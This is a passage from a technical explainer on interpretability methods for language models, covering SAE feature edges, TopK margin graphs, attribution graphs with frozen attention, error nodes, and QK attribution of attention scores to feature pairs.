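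| Exact ablation | n + 1 | 0 | 33 and 0 |
| Second-order correction, 1 step | 1 | n + 1 | 1 and 33 |
| Integrated gradients, one feature at a time | S × n | S × n | 320 and 320 |

A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so both methods that refine the estimate one feature at a time take more compute than ablating the feature. Zhang and Wang report that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on models with 8 billion parameters or more, and present their correction as the alternative that needs less compute. But they had to run exact patches on the same models to measure the errors. Exact ablation also shows how every downstream feature responds in a single run, which a backward pass does not.

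Sparse dictionaries make exact ablation even more practical, because only active features need to be ablated. Kramár and colleagues point out that some SAEs have 10 to 20 active features per token for a layer of 500 neurons, so there are 20 to 50 times fewer components to test.

The plain slope is therefore suited to shortlisting edges for exact ablation, as Nanda and Kramár et al. both recommend. Overestimating an edge does little harm, because the ablation will expose the error, but nobody will check an edge whose estimate is wrongly close to zero. The slope is most reliable for a single feature that makes up a small part of the residual stream, when few layers separate it from the target feature and no attention weights can change. It is least reliable in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Exact ablation is the better way to measure the size of an effect, unless the slope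 has already matched exact ablations for similar features in the same layers.

To check what the shortlist has missed, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining components. For a given component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with that of the subsets that don't. They use these averages to calculate an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect outside the shortlist. The check needs no gradients, so saturation can't distort it in the same way, but it relies on the effects of the components in a subset being roughly additive.

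## What happens when a change alters which features are active?

A better choice of slope makes the predicted encoder scores more accurate. But an activation also depends on the rule that decides which features are active, and a small change in a score can tip that decision. Take a TopK dictionary with k = 1 and two features, whose scores are 5.0 and 4.9. Suppose that ablating an upstream feature lowers the first score by 0.2 and leaves the second alone:

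| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score before and after | 5.0 → 4.8 | 4.9 → 4.9 |
| Activation before and after | 5.0 → 0 | 0 → 4.9 |
| True change in activation | −5.0 | +4.9 |
| Change predicted from the slopes | −0.2 | 0 |

The slopes predict both scores exactly, but the predicted activations are almost completely wrong. Feature 2 has no edge from the ablated feature because the ablation doesn't change its score. Its activation still rises from 0 to 4.9 because it replaces feature 1 among the active features.

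### Margins and the margin graph

Li calls the distance between a feature's score and the point where its status would change the feature's *margin*:

- for an active feature, its score minus the (k+1)th largest score
- for an inactive feature, its score minus the kth largest score

If the score to subtract is negative, we subtract zero instead, because TopK never keeps a negative score. Active features have positive margins and inactive ones have negative margins, such as 0.1 and −0.1 in the example. The definition holds all other scores fixed, but a real ablation changes most of them, so a feature can also switch on or off because a competing feature's score changed.

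Li compares two ways of predicting the downstream activations. Both begin with the same predicted change in the scores, Δp, which is the change in the upstream activation times that feature's column of W. They differ in the last step:

standard prediction = z + Δp for features that were already active, and 0 for all others

margin graph = TopK(p + Δp)

The margin graph updates every score and then reapplies the activation rule. In the example, it correctly computes TopK(4.8, 4.9) = (0, 4.9).

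To score a prediction, Li divides the length of its error vector by the length of the true change, counting all downstream features. Predicting no change gives an error of 100%, and the standard prediction in the example is barely better, at 98%.

If the layer is affine (linear plus a constant) along the change, applying the rule again gives exact activations. Even then, the standard prediction can be badly wrong. Its error is at least the square root of the share of the squared change that falls on newly active features. In the example, that share is 49%, so the error is at least 70%.

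For a curved layer, the earlier bound on the error of each score still applies. A feature is guaranteed to have its predicted status if its predicted margin is larger than its own bound plus the largest bound among its competitors. Halving the change cuts the bounds to a quarter, so many more features meet this condition.

Li could only estimate the constant in this bound, using three points along each change. His check, which used that estimate and a limit on the size of the change, accepted 668 million predictions of whether a feature would be active, and all of them were correct. However, most of these predictions were easy, because nearly all the features in a dictionary are inactive and most are far from the cutoff. For single ablations on public dictionaries, the check accepted only 6% to 29% of the margin graph's predictions that a feature would be active.

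### How often the active features change

The main experiments use five public pairs of TopK SAEs, four for versions of Pythia-70M and one for Pythia-160M. As in the earlier test of the slope, Li made three separate changes to each active upstream feature at 512 tokens: ablating it, halving it and reducing it by 10%. The work is a preprint by a single author, and the models are very small by current standards, but Li set the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them before running the predictions.

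An ablation changed the set of active downstream features in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair. Even a 10% reduction changed the set in 19% to 25% of cases. When an ablation changed the set, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. The activation of a typical switching feature changed 6 to 10 times as much as its score.

These rates can be consistent with Farnik and colleagues' test, in which only 2.1% of pairs had a near-zero slope but a large change, because that test followed one downstream feature at a time. If each of 32 active features had a 2.1% chance of switching off, independently of the others, at least one would switch off about half the time. The test also left out inactive features, which can switch on.

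Features near the cutoff can easily become inactive even without an ablation. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts and checked which features of TopK SAEs stayed active. In a GPT-2 dictionary with k = 128, the active features closest to the cutoff became inactive 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Some of these features should become inactive, because a paraphrase can remove the word they respond to.

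A larger k makes near-ties at the cutoff more common. When Huang and colleagues raised k from 32 to 128, the share of cases in which the kth and (k+1)th scores were less than 0.01 apart rose from 10% to 54%, even though reconstruction improved. Some of these near-ties are harmless, because with a large k the kth score is often negative, and the feature is then inactive whether or not it makes the top k.

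### What applying the rule again gains

The table gives the median error of each prediction. The margin graph's ablation errors are the same ones cited earlier as evidence about the slope across a whole block.

| Dictionaries | Margin graph, ablated | Standard, ablated | Standard, halved | Standard, reduced by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, public TopK (layers 3 and 4) | 12.1% | 73.9% | 70.2% | 1.7% |
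| Pythia-70M, Li's own TopK | 5.0% | 84.2% | 86.6% | 1.2% |
| Pythia-160M, public TopK | 3.2% | 77.4% | 75.9% | 0.7% |
| Pythia-70M (deduplicated), public TopK | 12.8% | 79.4% | 78.1% | 1.8% |
| Pythia-70M (deduplicated), public ReLU | 2.2% | 7.5% | 2.7% | 0.3% |

Most 10% reductions leave the active features unchanged. The median reflects those cases, so the standard prediction looks accurate in the last column even though a feature switches on or off in a fifth or a quarter of cases.

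Several variants on the first pair show where the improvement comes from. The errors here are medians over all three sizes of change:

| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Standard prediction | 56.4% |
| Standard prediction, attention weights recomputed exactly | 55.2% |
| All scores updated, but compared with the old cutoff | 51.6% |
| Margin graph | 3.3% |
| Margin graph, attention weights recomputed exactly | 2.4% |
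| Integrated gradients with 5 steps, rule applied again | 0.003% |

As the second row shows, better scores help little unless the rule is applied to them again. Including the inactive features isn't enough either, because the cutoff must also be updated to match the new scores. In the k = 1 example, keeping the old cutoff of 5.0 would leave no feature active, since the new scores are 4.8 and 4.9. The tiny error in the last row is expected, because integrated gradients are exact for a single feature apart from the error introduced by using a finite number of steps.

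### Finding features that an ablation would switch on

Ameisen and colleagues list inactive features as a gap in their attribution graphs, which show only active ones. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found that features for known people and answerable questions suppress a group of "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model answers a question therefore requires explaining why the "can't answer" features are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues suggest, among other approaches, looking for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active.

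The margin graph lists the features it predicts will switch on under each single ablation. On the five public TopK pairs, 80% to 90% of the listed features did switch on, and the lists included 82% to 92% of all the features that switched on.

With TopK, though, a feature that switches on was not necessarily suppressed. Feature 2 in the example switched on because it had the next-highest score. Li also ranked inactive features by other measures and, for each intervention, picked as many as actually switched on. On the main pair, picking the features with the largest predicted rise in score was right only 2.6% of the time. Picking those closest to the cutoff was right 43% of the time, and ranking by predicted score, which combines the two, was right 85% of the time. Someone looking for suppression should therefore also check that the feature's own score rises when the upstream feature is ablated.

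### How much depends on the activation rule

| Rule | A feature switches when its score crosses | Jump in its activation |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | a competitor's score | about the size of the cutoff |
| JumpReLU | its own threshold | the size of the threshold |
| ReLU | zero | none |

A ReLU feature's activation rises continuously from zero, so switching on or off has little effect. In the ReLU dictionaries, 69% of ablations switched at least one feature on or off, but the features that switched accounted for only 5% of the squared change in activations. The standard prediction's median error for ablation was 7.5%, compared with 79.4% for TopK dictionaries on the same model and layers.

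The activation rule probably explains most of this gap, but the two sets of dictionaries also differ in other ways. They were trained with different libraries. The ReLU dictionaries have many more active features per token, so each ablation probably removes less. They also reconstruct their layers less well, leaving 17% and 22% of the variance unexplained, compared with 13% and 16% for the TopK dictionaries.

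Li's experiments include no JumpReLU dictionaries, although Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU in their transcoders. If a JumpReLU feature had a threshold of 1 and a score of 1.05, lowering its score by 0.1 would drop its activation to zero. No other feature would become active in its place, because each feature has its own threshold. How often such jumps occur would depend on how many scores lie close to their thresholds.

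### Removing several features, and the time it takes

To predict the effect of ablating several features together, one adds up their predicted score changes and applies the rule once. The larger change brings more curvature, so the margin graph gets worse. These are the median errors on the main public pair:

| Features ablated together | Standard prediction | Margin graph | Integrated gradients, 5 steps |
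|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.5% | 34.7% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 61.3% | 42.5% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 49.8% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 67.0% | 12.4% |

The ablation in the last row removes every active feature at the token, and the margin graph does slightly worse than the standard prediction. Integrated gradients again include reapplying the rule.

The exact answer was also quick to compute. Li timed 48 changes per token, three sizes of change for each of the 16 active features. On an A100, a data-center graphics card, the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds and rerunning the block took 2.9. Applying the rule again added only about 0.1 milliseconds to the 10.2 that the standard prediction took, and nearly all the time went into the derivatives.

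The margin graph's time grows slowly with the number of changes, so it could eventually be faster. On the A100 it was still slower at 768 changes, the most Li tried, but on an Apple M4 it first became faster at 192 changes. With 16 active features there are only 136 ways to ablate one or two of them, so reaching 192 different changes means trying more scaling factors or larger groups. Predictions for larger groups are less accurate. These timings are for one block of a tiny model at one token, and the comparison could be different for effects that pass through many layers.

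A forecast can still help someone decide which features to work with. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) points out that people usually discover the side effects of steering a feature only after trying it on many inputs. It forecasts them from statistics of the feature itself, which take little compute to calculate. Choosing features this way gave cleaner steering on new texts, although the kind of improvement differed between models.

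### Why better activations can predict the output worse

Li tested whether more accurate activations give a more accurate prediction of the model's output, using subject-verb agreement with the main Pythia-70M pair. The prompts were phrases such as "The author near the cabinets", after which the model should give "is" a higher probability than "are".

He scaled down one upstream feature at the last token and recorded how much the model's preference changed. The preference is the difference between the two verbs' logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. He then took the original downstream vector, changed its features by the predicted amounts, and ran the rest of the model. The results cover the 4,893 changes whose true effect was at least 0.034:

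| Activations written into the model | Mean error in the preference |
|---|---|
| Standard prediction | 0.146 |
| Standard prediction plus randomly chosen new features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| True activations after the change | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The margin graph's error is nearly twice that of the standard prediction. The main problem is the reconstruction residual, the part of the vector that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. Li kept it at its original value, but in the real model it changes too. Inaccurate activations can't be the main problem, because the error is almost as large with the true activations.

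The k = 1 example shows why this matters. Let the two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the layer's vector be (5.0, 4.9), so that each score is one coordinate:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer's vector | (5.0, 4.9) | (4.8, 4.9) | (−0.2, 0) |
| Reconstruction | (5.0, 0) | (0, 4.9) | (−5.0, +4.9) |
| Residual | (0, 4.9) | (4.8, 0) | (+4.8, −4.9) |

The layer's vector barely changes, because a change in the residual cancels nearly all of the large change in the reconstruction. Writing the true new activations into the model while keeping the old residual gives (0, 9.8), far from the correct (4.8, 4.9). The standard prediction changes only feature 1, by −0.2, and gives exactly the correct vector.

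In this example, the second coordinate was 4.9 all along. The dictionary moved it from the residual to a feature, but nothing resembling a switch happened inside the model. Real dictionaries are more complicated, but the pattern is similar. At the median, the features that switched produced a decoded change 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the layer's whole change on the public TopK pairs, and 0.045 times as long on the ReLU pair.

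Li also proves a lower bound for when one feature switches on and another switches off. The decoded change from these two features has a length of at least the cutoff times the distance between their decoder directions, minus three times the largest change in any score. In the example, this bound is 5.0 × 1.41 − 0.6, or about 6.5, and the actual length is 7.0. The first term doesn't shrink with the size of the ablation, so even a very small ablation can cause a large decoded change.

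The test covers one pair of dictionaries and one task, so the methods could rank differently on others. Li had planned a second task, repeating a token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, but Pythia-70M did it too poorly to qualify. The cancellation is less in doubt, because it follows from the definition of the residual and appeared on all the TopK pairs.

The same problem affects predictions that go through two blocks. One method is to predict the activations in the middle layer, decode them into a vector, and pass that vector through the second block. On layers 3, 4 and 5 of Pythia-70M, this gave a median error of 99.9% with the margin graph and 99.6% even with the true middle activations. Carrying the derivative through both blocks without decoding in between gave an error of 5.3%.

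The error was 88.4% with the standard prediction at both layers, which amounts to multiplying two feature-to-feature Jacobians, each restricted to active features. Multiplying the edges between neighboring SAEs therefore doesn't accurately give a feature's effect two layers later, because the product omits the change in the middle residual.

Attribution graphs that use transcoders avoid part of this problem because the residual stream carries a feature's effect directly to later layers, and only the MLP outputs pass through a dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues put whatever the transcoder misses into error nodes, but these have no incoming edges, so the graph still omits any change in the error. Li tested only SAEs, so we can't estimate the size of this omission from his figures.

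## What do attribution graphs with frozen attention capture, and what do they leave out?

An attribution graph breaks down how a model reached its output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it by altering the model so that everything between two features is linear. Curvature then can't make a slope wrong, and the edges into a feature sum exactly to its encoder score. But the altered model's attention pattern is fixed to the original's on that prompt, so the graph can't show what produced that pattern.

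### The local replacement model

Three kinds of nonlinear step lie between one feature and another in a transformer. The first is the MLP. Another is the softmax in each attention head, which turns the head's scores for earlier tokens into positive weights that sum to 1. The last is normalization, which divides each vector by a measure of its size. Ameisen and colleagues run the original model once on the prompt and then build a *local replacement model*, which differs from it in three ways:

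1. Cross-layer transcoder features take the place of every MLP.
2. Each attention head reuses its attention weights from the original run, and each normalization layer divides by the same number as it did then.
3. At every token and layer, a constant error term adds back the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder missed.

Ameisen and colleagues first tested a replacement model without the error terms, in which attention and normalization worked as usual. With their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, its most likely next token matched the original's for only about half of the test prompts. With the error terms and the frozen values, every activation and output matches the original exactly, but only on the prompt from which those terms and values were computed.

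The graph has a node for each active feature at each token, each token's embedding, each error term and each likely next token.

Much of this builds on the transcoder circuits of Dunefsky and colleagues. At the same token, an edge in their circuits is the upstream activation, which depends on the input, times the fixed weight eⱼ · dᵢ from earlier. If feature i is at an earlier token, an attention head h has to carry its effect forward, and the edge becomes

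edge through head h = uᵢ × (attention weight) × eⱼ · (OVₕ dᵢ)

The head applies a fixed matrix, OVₕ, to whatever it copies. The attention weight depends on the input, but Dunefsky and colleagues take it as given and don't explain it. Ameisen and colleagues extended the method to cross-layer transcoders and added the error nodes.

### The formula for an edge

In a deep model, an effect can pass through several heads in different layers on its way from i to j. At each layer it either stays in the residual stream, which leaves it unchanged, or goes through a head, which multiplies it by that head's attention weight and OV matrix. Multiplying the steps along a path gives one matrix, and adding the matrices for all possible paths gives the frozen Jacobian, J*. The edge is then

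edge from i to j = uᵢ × eⱼ · (J* dᵢ)

This is the earlier edge formula with J* in place of J. A cross-layer feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, so its edge is the sum of these terms over the layers between i and j.

There are too many paths to list. In a model with 12 heads per layer, 13⁵, or about 371,000, paths connect two features at the same token and five layers apart. Ameisen and colleagues compute the sum over all paths using automatic differentiation with *stop-gradients*, which make the software treat the attention patterns, normalization denominators and MLP outputs as constants. One backward pass from eⱼ then gives all the edges into feature j, from every earlier token and layer.

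The stop-gradients on the MLP outputs also ensure that edges measure only direct effects. If feature i affects feature j only through a third feature k, the edge from i to j is zero, and the effect appears as an edge from i to k and another from k to j.

Because every step between features is now linear, the vector that feature j reads is a sum with one term for each earlier node:

x = Σᵢ uᵢ J* dᵢ + (the same for embeddings and error terms)

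Taking the dot product with eⱼ turns each term into an edge, so

score of j = sum of all edges into j

plus any constant biases. (The formula for this sum in *Circuit Tracing* leaves out the activations uᵢ, apparently by mistake.) If the edges into a feature are 2, 1.5 and −0.5, its score is 3.

### What the exact sum covers

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes these edges as exact "conditional on the model's attention patterns and layer normalization denominators". The edges divide up a score that the model produced. But removing an upstream feature wouldn't necessarily lower the score by the size of its edge, because the original model would then recompute its attention patterns, denominators and MLP outputs.

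Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate farther away. This comparison slightly overstates the model's accuracy. A first-order Taylor approximation has the right value and slope at its starting point, but the local replacement model is guaranteed to have only the right value, so its response to even a very small change can be wrong.

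Suppose an attention head attends to two earlier positions. It would add 4 to a downstream feature's score if all its attention went to the first position, and 0 if all of it went to the second. The two positions have equal attention scores, so each gets a weight of 0.5 and the head adds 2.

Now suppose another feature, r, becomes active and raises the first position's attention score by ln 3, or about 1.1. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so the first position gets three times the weight of the second. Its weight rises to 0.75, and the head adds 3.

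| | r inactive | r active |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on the two positions | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Amount the head adds | 2 | 3 |
| Edge from the feature that supplies the 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Edge from r through this head | none | 0 |

When r is active, the graph attributes the whole downstream score of 3 to the feature at the first position. The edge from r is zero, although ablating r would lower the score by 1. Comparing the graphs with and without r active would show the first feature's edge growing from 2 to 3, but neither graph would connect that growth to r.

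The derivative could instead pass through the softmax. With r active, the slope of the head's output with respect to the first attention score is 0.75 × (4 − 3) = 0.75. The edge from r would be 0.75 × 1.1, or about 0.82, which is a fair estimate of its true effect of 1. But the two edges would then sum to 3.82, while the head adds only 3. Freezing the attention weights makes the edges sum correctly but leaves out r's effect. *ADAG* (2026), which traces circuits of neurons, also uses a replacement model whose output on the given input is unchanged. In that model, activation times gradient is "conservative", meaning that the contributions sum to the total.

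Ordinary gradients through the softmax can also miss an important attention score. If both positions supplied the value 4, shifting attention between them would not change the output, so the gradient would be zero. *GIM* (2025) describes this as a form of self-repair, in which the softmax redistributes attention and hides the influence of the scores.

### The word "National"

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their graphs miss an effect of this kind in one of their main examples. The 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote the word's first letter in the correct position, such as "say D_" and "say _A". These lead to a "say DAG" feature and to the output. Other features mark that the text is in an acronym and that the acronym starts with N.

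"National" has almost no influence on the output in this graph. The researchers hypothesize that it matters mainly by affecting where the model attends. For example, the model has to copy letters from the words after "National", so features for "National" might direct attention heads to "Digital". The edges from "Digital" would then depend on the "National" features, but no edge from "National" would show this.

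Alternatively, "National" may contribute little at this point, since its letter is already in the prompt. The paper's experiments don't settle the question, because Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns at their original values when they reversed the sign of groups of features. A better test would be to ablate the features for "National" with attention free to change, then again with attention frozen. If "National" matters mainly through its effect on attention, the first ablation should do much more damage.

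In other cases the graph clearly leaves out the main step. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output, which show that the model copied the name but not why it attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph leads from the letter B in the list of options to the answer "B", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

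Ameisen and colleagues write that they chose case studies where attention was not central, and that in many other cases the limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless". An edge also sums the contributions of all attention heads, so it doesn't show which head carried the information. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) set out to fill this second gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

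### Normalization

Freezing denominators also hides effects. Suppose a layer divides each vector by its length. The vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). If one upstream feature supplies the 3 and another supplies the 4, a downstream feature that reads the first coordinate has a score of 0.6. With the length frozen at 5, the edge from the first feature is 0.6 and the edge from the second is 0, even though the second feature contributes to the length.

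Ablating the second feature leaves (3, 0), which has length 3 and normalizes to (1, 0). The downstream score rises from 0.6 to 1, although the edge from the ablated feature is zero. With the denominator frozen at 5, the score would stay at 0.6.

The effect is large here because the ablated feature made up most of the vector. A single feature is usually a much smaller part of the residual stream, but changing the denominator affects everything the next layer reads, and larger interventions can change the denominator a lot. *GIM* cites earlier work in which normalization compensated for the ablation of whole layers by scaling up the remaining signals. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen denominators are one reason their replacement model often gets the size of a perturbation's effect wrong.

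### Error nodes

Because error nodes have no incoming edges, the graph can't show which features produced the errors. With the largest transcoders, the average error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In the acronym graph, a feature that promotes "DA" as part of an acronym gets its two largest inputs, 0.098 and 0.083, from features for "Digital" and "Analytics". The third largest, 0.071, comes from the error node for the MLP in layer 12 at the final "N". That error may depend on "National", "Digital" or any other earlier word, so the graph could have lost the influence of "National" through this error node as well as through frozen attention.

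Errors also matter more when they come late in a chain of effects. To measure how much of the output traces back to them, Ameisen and colleagues replace all edges with their absolute values and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the total influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

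All paths begin at either a token embedding or an error node, so the share that begins at embeddings measures how much of the output the graph explains all the way from the input. In an example graph for "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", this share was 61%. With a separate transcoder for each layer, it fell to 37%, partly because the paths are longer and each step adds another chance of running into an error.

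On unusual text, error nodes can make up most of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

The same influence scores are used to prune the graph, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning first keeps only the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes. It then removes edges between the remaining nodes. Since the scores use absolute values, two large effects that cancel each other can both stay in the graph.

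### Thresholds

A feature's edges add up to its score, and the activation rule still applies to that score. If the feature with edges of 2, 1.5 and −0.5 has a JumpReLU threshold of 2, its score of 3 is above the threshold, so its activation is also 3.

| Upstream feature ablated | Score | Activation | Change in activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | – |
| The one with edge 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
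| The one with edge 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −3 |
| The one with edge −0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | +0.5 |

The first two ablations have the same effect on the activation despite their different edges, because each switches the feature off. If the threshold had been 0.5, they would have lowered the activation by exactly 2 and 1.5, respectively. The edges are the same for both thresholds, so they don't show how close a feature is to switching off. Inactive features don't appear in the graph unless someone adds them by hand.

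### Why researchers still freeze attention

Freezing attention separates what a head copies from how its attention pattern is computed. Elhage and colleagues had already made this separation and studied the copying with the pattern held fixed. When the pattern is fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a single number.

For many questions, knowing what information arrived is enough. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this in nine case studies where they tried to infer what a GPT-2 Small feature responds to without reading the text that activates it. In one, they traced a feature's inputs to earlier features for a semicolon at the current token, a year just before it, a surname before that, and an opening parenthesis further back. Without having to explain why the heads attended to the year or the surname, they guessed that the feature responds to semicolons between citations in parentheses.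 The texts that activate it most confirmed this.

Hanna and Ameisen used frozen graphs to study how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model predicts "an", which fits "accountant", the word that should follow. In the graph, features for "accountant" feed into features for saying "a" or "an", and these raise the score of "an".

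Ablating the features for the planned word made the models worse at predicting "an" but had almost no effect on prompts where the answer was "a", the more common article. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the same features while holding all other features fixed, the effects were much weaker. This fits the two-step path in the graph, since most of the influence seems to pass through intermediate features. The ablations support the role of the planned-word features, but they don't rule out a role for attention.

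More recent work also freezes attention. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) freezes attention and normalization in a Gemma model that takes images as well as text. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends the method to the image generator FLUX.1, stores the attention weights as constants and leaves explaining them to future work as "a separate, harder problem".

Attributing an attention score to features is harder because the score depends on two positions, the query and the key. Ameisen and colleagues note that one can still divide the score, but only among pairs of features, one from each position. With about 100 active features per token, each head has about 10,000 feature pairs for every two tokens.

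## How can an attention pattern be traced to pairs of features?

How much a head attends from one token to an earlier one depends on a score for the two. The later token is the query position and the earlier one the key position. If x is the residual stream vector at the query position and y the one at the key position, then

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) / √d

W_Q and W_K are two of the head's weight matrices, and d is the number of entries in the vectors they produce.

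This score is *bilinear*, meaning it is linear in each of x and y when the other is fixed. If x and y are both sums of features, the score expands into a sum with one term for each pair of features, one from x and one from y. Kamath and colleagues use this expansion to explain attention patterns, which ordinary attribution graphs treat as fixed.

### Expanding the score

An SAE on the residual stream writes each of the two vectors as a sum of active features, a bias b and an error:

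x = Σᵢ uᵢdᵢ + b + ε  and  y = Σⱼ vⱼdⱼ + b + ε′

Here uᵢ and vⱼ are the activations at the query and key positions. Writing W_QK for W_QᵀW_K/√d, we get

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ vⱼ (dᵢ · W_QK dⱼ) + terms that involve a bias or an error

This expansion is called *QK attribution*, and its terms sum exactly to the score if any normalization before the head is frozen. The number in brackets depends only on the weights of the model and the dictionary. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives the same expansion and treats these numbers as potentials, which affect a score only when both features are active.

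Here is a made-up case with two features on each side:

| | Key: "name of an aunt", activation 3 | Key: "capitalized word", activation 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query: "about to name an aunt", activation 2 | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 3.4 |
| Query: "start of a clause", activation 1 | 1 × 3 × (−0.3) = −0.9 | 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Total | 2.1 | 0.5 | 2.6 |

If the bias and error terms add 0.4, the score is 3.0, and most of it comes from the first pair.

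Leaving the bias and error terms aside, ablating the first query feature lowers the score by 3.4, and ablating the first key feature lowers it by 2.1. Ablating both lowers it by 2.5 rather than by the sum of 5.5, because the sum counts the pair's entry in the table, 3.0, twice. The joint interaction between a query-side and a key-side feature in an attention score can therefore be read directly from the expansion. Two features at the same position have no joint interaction in the score, since the score is linear in each vector.

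### A high score can still lose

The softmax responds only to differences between scores. Suppose two positions have scores of 3.0 and 1.0, so the first gets 88% of the attention and the second 12%. Suppose also that the same pair of features contributes 3.0 at both positions, while the other terms sum to zero at the first and −2.0 at the second. The pair is the largest term at both positions, but removing it from both would leave the attention weights unchanged, because the difference in scores comes entirely from the other terms.

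Listing the largest pairs at the attended position can therefore give the wrong explanation. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the pairs at every position, including those that lower a score, but they have no automatic way to find the inhibitory pairs that matter. To compare two positions, one can subtract one table from the other, because the difference between the scores equals the log of the ratio of the attention weights. But a long prompt has hundreds of competing positions, and each would need its own comparison.

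*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) analyzes relative attention in this way, but replaces the learned dictionary with singular vectors of the head's weights, which come in matched pairs of query and key directions. In Pythia heads involved in the John and Mary task, relative attention generally came to depend on fewer of these pairs as training progressed.

### Finding the heads that carry an edge

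QK attribution explains one head's score for one pair of positions. To apply it to an edge in an attribution graph, one has to know which heads carry that edge. The ordinary graph doesn't record this, and with 12 heads per layer, every extra layer between two features multiplies the number of paths to check by 13.

Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by placing features at every layer, so that each edge spans one layer and passes through at most one head at a time. The attention part of an edge from feature s to feature t is then a short sum, with one term for each head:

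loading of head h = uₛ uₜ (dₜ · OVₕ dₛ) × (attention weight of h)

These terms are the *head loadings*. Suppose uₛ = 2 and uₜ = 1.5. One head has an attention weight of 0.9 and a dot product of 0.8, so its loading is 2.16. Another has a weight of 0.1 and a dot product of 0.5, for a loading of 0.15. The first head carries 94% of the attention part, so its score is the one to expand into feature pairs. (The formula uses the downstream feature's decoder direction, where other edge formulas use its encoder row, so these edges don't add up to an encoder score.)

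Features at every layer could come from SAEs on the attention outputs, a replacement for attention layers called a multitoken transcoder, or SAEs on the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues chose residual-stream SAEs because, with the other two, reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. The disadvantage is that the graph again includes the original MLPs, so an edge through an MLP is a slope at one point and may hold only for that prompt.

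### How the model finds "Sally"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" by copying "Sally", but the frozen graph did not explain why it attends to that name. Kamath and colleagues used head loadings to trace the copying to a small set of heads. The feature pairs that contribute to those heads' attention scores suggest that the heads attend both to names in general and, more specifically, to the name of an aunt or uncle.

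The second rule works only if the "Sally" position already holds the information that Sally is an aunt. Other heads copy it there from the first "Aunt". Their attention scores come mainly from "first name" features on the query side and features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." on the key side. These heads then write a "last token was Aunt" feature at "Sally".

To test the first step, the researchers picked the heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where those heads compute their attention scores. The information available for copying stayed the same, but the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. Because the change was confined to the scores, this is much better evidence about the attention pattern than an ordinary ablation would be.

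The test required changing many heads, and the researchers suspect this is because heads compensate for one another. When one stops attending to "Sally", another in a later layer starts to. Changing fewer than half as many heads had the same effect when the patterns of all other heads were frozen. Ablating a feature pair in a single head could therefore make an important pair look unimportant.

A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows why a single pair of features is often too simple an explanation. After the second "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". Features for "Mary" on the query side match "token after Mary" features on the key side, and the aunt-or-uncle features on the two sides match each other. Features from different pairs interact only weakly. A head that multiplied one number per query token by one number per key token couldn't produce this pattern. The researchers also found smaller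 contributions, including one from the query-side bias that favors names in general. They ignored word order, although a model should presumably favor the most recent matching name.

### How the model finds the right option

On the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, QK attribution explains the attention to option B, which the frozen graph could not. The heads that carry the edge respond to "correct answer" features on the key side. The query-side bias favors these features, so the heads always favor correct answers, and more strongly when query-side features indicate that a multiple-choice answer is due.

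Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. In two further tests, they also added these features to option A or option C. They report that the resulting changes in the model's answer confirmed the mechanism.

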